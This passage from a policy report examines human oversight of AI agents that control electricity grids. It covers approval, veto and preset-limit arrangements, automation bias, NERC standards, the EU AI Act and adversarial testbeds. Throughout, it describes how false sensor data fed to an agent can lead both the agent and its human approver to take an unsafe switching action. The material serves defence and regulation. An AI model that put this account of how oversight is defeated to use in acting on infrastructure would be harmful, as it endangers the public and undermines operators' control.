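Switching is harder to limit because a breaker is either open or closed. A utility can limit how many lines an agent may open in an hour, but in the five-line corridor a single open line was enough to remove the safety margin. In that corridor, the utility would need a list of lines that the agent may never open by itself.

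Staged release extends the trial step to the whole action. The agent releases a quarter of a request, waits for readings, and continues only if the grid has responded as predicted. If each stage took five minutes, the full request would take twenty. The readings have to come from a channel the attacker does not control, or the attacker could fake the expected response at every stage.

An action is also less risky if it can be undone quickly. In the three-bus grid, a device that measured the current on line 1–3 locally could close line 2–3 again before the relay acted, even while the SCADA readings were false. Other actions are harder to reverse. A large power station can take hours to restart, and reconnecting customers does not undo the harm an outage has already caused. A utility could therefore require an operator's approval only for actions that cannot be reversed within minutes.

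## Human authorisation and the rules that require it

An operator who approves an agent's action usually sees the same SCADA values and state estimate that the agent used. The operator can therefore catch poor reasoning, but can catch false data only with other evidence and enough time to use it. NERC's operating standards require certified operators in control rooms and procedures for judging data quality. They do not require a person to approve each action that software takes, and automatic generation control has long adjusted generators without it.

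### What an operator authorises

Control rooms vary, but taking a transmission line out of service for maintenance usually involves several people.

1. An operator or engineer writes a switching order, which lists every breaker and switch in the sequence staff must follow.
2. A colleague checks the list against the network diagram.
3. The operator on shift runs contingency analysis with the line out and decides whether conditions allow the work.
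4. The operator opens the breakers through SCADA or phones instructions to a crew. The crew repeats each instruction, and the operator confirms it before anyone touches the equipment.

Having the crew repeat an instruction can reveal that they heard "line 1–3" instead of "line 2–3", but not whether the instruction was right. In the three-bus grid, the crew could correctly repeat an order to open line 2–3, and opening it would still overload line 1–3. The colleague's check has a similar limit, because two people who read the same false estimate will both see an idle line. However, a colleague who remembers that bus 3 drew 150 MW yesterday may ask why it now draws 90 MW.

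The operators who give these orders must be certified under NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2), which covers real-time posts that control the bulk grid. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires their employers to use a systematic approach to training. NERC also has a standard for how operators communicate, and *Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement* (2025), from Nova Scotia's utility regulator (NSUARB), lists it as binding in that province.

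NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by instructing others. Power stations and distribution companies must obey those instructions unless they physically cannot or obeying would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. In an emergency, an operator can therefore order a power station to cut its output or a distribution company to disconnect customers.

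None of those exceptions covers an instruction based on false data. A power station's staff could phone back to question a strange order, but doubt alone would not excuse them from following it. If an agent recommends a harmful change and an operator issues it as an instruction, the change becomes binding on companies whose own readings may be correct.

### Approval, veto and preset limits

A utility can involve people in an agent's decisions in three main ways, which differ most in what happens when nobody responds. The timescales in the table are rough judgements based on how long a person needs to check an action.

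| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Suitable timescale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Nothing happens | Tens of minutes or longer | Taking a line out for maintenance |
| Supervision with a veto | The action goes ahead | Several minutes to half an hour | Raising a generator's output in small steps |
| Automatic action within preset limits | The agent keeps acting within its limits | Seconds to minutes | Changing a group of batteries by up to 10 MW |

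Checking a request before approving it may take longer than expected. If an operator takes one minute to read the request, two to run contingency analysis and ten to reach someone at the substation, the check takes 13 minutes. The Greek control-room prototype gives an operator 300 seconds (five minutes) by default, which would run out during the phone call. That default is reasonable for starting a simulation, but with a real breaker the operator would be under pressure to decide without word from the substation, the only evidence here that could expose false data.

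A veto takes less of the operator's time because most actions go ahead without a reply. However, an operator who does not reply may agree with the action or may be busy with another fault. Operators are most likely to miss a request during a major disturbance, when alarms pile up and a wrong action would do the most harm. A veto therefore suits small changes that staff can reverse, but not line switching.

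Preset limits let people decide in advance what an agent may do. Engineers can spend weeks deciding how far and how fast it may change the output of a group of batteries, and test the limits against past events. Nobody has to judge a reading under pressure, and false data cannot loosen the limits because they are fixed.

Some events happen too fast for a person to respond. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that NERC issued its most serious type of alert in May 2026 after sudden drops in data-centre demand like those in Virginia. The alert set out seven actions for grid companies, which had until 3 August to respond. ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that enforces NERC's standards, describes such events in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) as "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". The alert concerns data centres as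 customers, but a person asked to approve an agent's action during such an event would have just as little time.

One agent could work under all three arrangements. A utility might let it adjust battery output by up to 10 MW on its own, give operators ten minutes to veto a larger change, and require their approval before it opens any transmission line. The utility could also reduce the agent's authority when a detector flags sensor data as suspect. That would help only if the operator who took over had more reliable information than the suspect readings.

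### Whether approval catches false data

The chance that an unsafe action gets past both an agent and an operator is

P(both wrong) = P(agent wrong) × P(operator wrong, given that the agent is wrong)

Suppose, for illustration, that false data misleads an agent on one request in 100. An operator with separate evidence might miss one in ten of those, allowing one unsafe action per 1,000 requests. An operator with only the agent's data might miss nine in ten, allowing nine unsafe actions per 1,000 requests. To estimate the value of approval, a utility therefore needs to know how often operators make mistakes on requests where false data has misled the agent, rather than how often they make mistakes in general.

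In the three-bus grid, an operator who checked every number on the screen would have good reason to approve opening line 2–3, and studying the same screen more carefully would not help.

To judge an agent's request, the operator needs a reading from a channel that the attacker does not control, such as the smart meters at bus 3. The operator also needs to know where the agent got each number, how old it is and whether anyone has confirmed it by another route. An operator could easily approve a request that states only that line 1–3 will stay at 90 MW. The request would be more useful if it added that the figure comes entirely from SCADA, that no other source has confirmed it, and that the reported load at bus 3 fell by 60 MW this morning.

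The other two needs are enough time to investigate and someone to call. A worker at the bus 3 substation could read the local instruments and report 150 MW. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* similarly recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against alternative sensors, including voltage readings and their own senses. Nine cyber and security agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA, published it in December 2025. They use "operational technology" to mean computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

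Phone calls are slower than data links, and people make mistakes too. In 2003, an operator told a MISO engineer that a failed line was in service. A call is most useful when the person at the other end looks at the equipment, because someone reading from another screen may repeat the same false value.

### Reliance on automation, alarms and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about two-thirds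 of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were reliable.

The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, so the percentages do not carry over to certified grid operators. The task was also easier in one way than handling a false-data attack, because the gauges were always accurate. During such an attack on a control room, the gauges and the agent's advice could both be wrong.

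Experienced professionals make similar errors, as Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found in *Automation Bias* when they tested airline pilots in a simulator. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. This is a correlation, and the researchers' attempt to make pilots more accountable had no significant effect. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there, which is a good reason to log what the operator's screen showed rather than rely on a later interview.

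When FirstEnergy's alarms failed in 2003, operators in its control room took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The students similarly overlooked events that their aid had missed, though the operators also lacked other tools and information.

Routine approvals could make this worse by giving operators almost no practice at refusing. If an agent sends one request every five minutes, an operator receives 144 in a 12-hour shift and 21,600 in a year of 150 shifts. If one request in 10,000 rests on false data, the operator will see about two a year among thousands that deserve approval. A utility could add test requests with known errors and count how many each shift catches. It would have to run them in a simulator or block their execution, and keep them from distracting staff during a real emergency.

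False alarms add to operators' workload. CISA and the other agencies warn that alarm errors from AI can distract operators and lead to further human error. They advise owners to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur. The same base-rate problem affects detectors of false data.

The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The agencies give no measurements, but the concern is plausible for an agent that handles nearly all routine switching. Its operators would have to take over when the agent or its data fails, which is when the work is hardest. Regular shifts without the agent would keep them in practice, but the utility would lose some of the efficiency it bought the agent for.

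### When a person makes the outcome worse

Requiring approval can delay a correct action. Suppose line 1–3 is at 130% of its rating, and an agent that measures the line's current locally proposes to reduce the flow. The operator's screen has frozen at this morning's 90 MW, so the request looks pointless and the operator refuses it. The agent has the better evidence, but the need for approval keeps the line overloaded.

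A step that depends on a person can also come too late. In Spain in 2025, operators ran out of time to connect reactors by hand.

Xia's script with fixed checking rules raises another objection. If engineers can write down a check, software can often make it more consistently than a tired or hurried operator. An operator is more useful for evidence the software doesn't receive, such as a call from a neighbouring utility, a crew's report or the knowledge that a factory has closed for the week.

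Fast actions are better left to a local control with preset limits than to human authorisation. For slow actions that are hard to reverse, such as opening a line whose loss would leave a city's supply insecure, waiting a few minutes for approval by phone does little harm and may prevent a large outage.

### What NERC's standards require

NERC's standards are law in the United States because the Federal Power Act lets FERC, the federal energy regulator, certify a body to write and enforce them, subject to FERC's approval. Canadian provinces adopt them on their own dates. *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, lists April 2024 as the province's date for TOP-001-6. The table lists the standards that matter most for an agent's data and how each would likely affect a set of false readings that agree with one another.

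| Standard | What it requires | Effect on consistent false data |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001-6 | An assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes | Little, because the assessment can use the same data |
| TOP-010-1(i) and IRO-018-1(i) | Criteria for data quality, indicators for operators and a monitor on the alarm software | Little, if the readings are recent and in range |
| PER-003-2 | Certified operators in real-time posts | Depends on what other evidence they have |
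| CIP-012-2 | Cyber security for communications between control centres | None, if someone alters the data before they reach a control centre |

The assessment required at least every 30 minutes covers current conditions and possible outages. Many control centres run contingency analysis every few minutes. In 2003, assessments at 15:04 and 15:34 would have met this requirement, although two large lines failed between them. A 30-minute interval offers very little protection when an agent acts every minute.

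Several other duties in TOP-001-6 address failures like those in Ohio. A transmission operator must tell its reliability coordinator, the body that oversees a wider area, about any unplanned loss of monitoring lasting 30 minutes or more. When companies have different limits for the same equipment, NERC requires them to use the strictest one. Operators on shift must also have authority over planned outages of monitoring equipment, so IT staff cannot switch off a data link for maintenance without their agreement.

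Control centres must have redundant data links that follow different routes, and must test them at least every 90 days. If a test fails, they have two hours to start restoring the backup. These requirements protect against a broken link but not a false reading, because both routes can deliver the same wrong number from the same meter.

NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, or TOP-010, directly addresses data quality. It requires a procedure with criteria for judging real-time data, a way to show operators the result, and steps for working with data suppliers to fix problems. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, or IRO-018-1(i), sets the same requirements for reliability coordinators.

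The standards leave the criteria to each company. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) suggests looking for values that are outside a set range, have not changed within a set time, were entered by hand, or otherwise seem invalid or suspect. For the state estimate and other analysis, it suggests checking whether the calculation reached a solution and how well the result matches the readings.

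The five false readings in the three-bus grid would pass all the specific tests because they are in range, arrive on time, were not entered by hand, and match the estimate exactly. Only the open-ended category of suspect data could catch them. A company could use that category to require a comparison with smart meters before any major switching, but it could also comply by doing much less.

The standards would do more against accidental faults. Both require a monitor that warns operators when their alarm software fails, and according to the 2020 document, a stalled alarm program must not also stop the monitor. FirstEnergy's staff went almost an hour and a half without such a warning. FERC did not approve IRO-018 until September 2016, 13 years after that blackout, so a binding rule for AI agents could arrive long after utilities start using them.

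Recent additions to the rules improve the supply of data more than its accuracy. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP July 2026 Update Letter* (2026) records that CIP-012-2 took effect on 1 July 2026. That standard covers links between control centres, so a meter reading that someone alters at a substation can still travel over a secure link. In 2026 FERC approved new standards for the data that grid companies must provide, partly to help operators manage solar, wind and battery plants. According to Texas RE, two of these, IRO-010-6 and TOP-003-8, become enforceable in April 2029.

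The most serious gap is in distribution. PER-003 covers reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities, so it does not require certification for someone who supervises an agent on a local network. TOP-001 requires distribution companies to obey instructions but not to assess their own networks every 30 minutes. An aggregator that runs thousands of home batteries may have no role under either standard. False data is hardest to detect on distribution networks, and agents are likely to be given control of equipment there first.

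### Electricity supply under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act's binding duties for such systems have been delayed until December 2027, so they do not yet apply to a system that a European utility installs today.

It is uncertain which grid agents the Act will cover. Its preamble describes a safety component of critical infrastructure as something that directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and safety, but that the system can function without. An agent that detects and relieves overloads seems to fit. An agent that only finds the cheapest generation may not, even though a wrong dispatch could also overload a line.

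The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the system's output. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, so supervision with a veto or preset limits could comply if it suited the risk.

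The Act also requires accuracy, robustness and protection against attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, including inputs designed to make a model err. This clearly covers small input changes that cause a learned policy to err, but it is less clear how it applies when an optimiser calculates correctly from false readings. A supplier could blame the utility's meters, and the utility could reply that a high-risk system should have checked the readings.

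### The nine agencies' advice

The nine agencies' guidance addresses AI agents directly, but it is voluntary. Its fourth principle covers oversight and failsafes, and is based on the view that people remain responsible for safety. The agencies advise owners to keep people involved in critical decisions and to be careful with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can grow before operators notice them.

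CISA and its partners recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to bring a person into the decision when AI changes control logic. For a grid agent, this could mean sending an operator any action that would load a line above 80% of its rating. But if false data makes the agent calculate a loading below 80%, the threshold will not trigger. The alternative sensor matters more because it can still trigger the review.

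Under the failsafe advice, owners should decide in advance when an AI system will fall back to conventional automation or manual control, write down how to bypass or replace it, and include its failure in their emergency plans. They should also log the system's inputs and outputs, with timestamps, under an identity separate from any human user's, so that investigators can tell an agent's command from an operator's.

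The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access into it. That suits an agent that advises, but one that operates breakers needs some way back into the network. The guidance offers little help with that case, because its most detailed monitoring example is a maintenance system that can only read data.

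NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is also advisory. Utilities can use it when writing their own procedures, but NERC cannot penalise a company for ignoring it because it is not an approved standard.

### New York's audit and the federal testbeds

State regulators can examine a utility's operations directly, which they could not do through national guidance alone. New York's 2026 audit examined how the state's utilities use AI, and Walton's report on it highlights the risk of growing dependency. In this kind of audit, auditors could test whether staff can still run the network without the software, which is easier than testing whether an agent would resist false data. The findings bind utilities only if regulators follow them with an order.

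The US Department of Energy has built two testbeds that could supply the missing evidence. In April, its energy security office, CESER, launched the Mjölnir testbed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CESER, 2026). Utilities and suppliers can upload an AI model and run attacks against it. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how well it works when other things fail. Users can compare models on the same tests before they buy one.

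Mjölnir tests models, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. Stormbreaker, which CESER (2026) announced in July, therefore lets users change one part of an agent at a time, such as its prompt or a tool, and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails.

Both methods would work for testing how agents handle false sensor data. Researchers could falsify one reading, then two, then five, and record when the agent first approves an unsafe action. They could then repeat the test with smart-meter data as a second source and measure how much it helps. CESER's announcements include no results for either testbed and no tests of an operator and an agent working together. Utilities don't have to use the testbeds, so they can deploy an agent that hasn't been tested in either.

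### What the rules leave open

No NERC standard described here requires a utility to confirm an agent's data through an independent channel before the agent acts. A narrow rule could start with the actions hardest to reverse. Before an agent opened a transmission line, for example, the utility would have to use a source outside SCADA to confirm the flow on the lines most affected. This would slow some maintenance and require new instruments in places, but it would address the case where an operator approves an action after seeing the same false data as the agent.

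The record-keeping requirements are another weakness. Under IRO-018, a reliability coordinator must keep evidence about the quality of its analysis for a rolling 30 days, and operator logs and voice recordings for at least 90 days, unless an investigation requires longer. If investigators discovered a subtle falsification after four months, the relevant records might be gone. The standard also does not require a record of the exact readings, prompts and tool results behind an agent's decision, although the nine agencies recommend keeping one.

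These rules also do not set a minimum for how well a human check must work. A company can show that a certified operator approved an action without showing that the operator had any realistic chance of spotting a false reading. Tests with deliberately false requests would measure that chance, and they could begin in the training simulators many operators already use.
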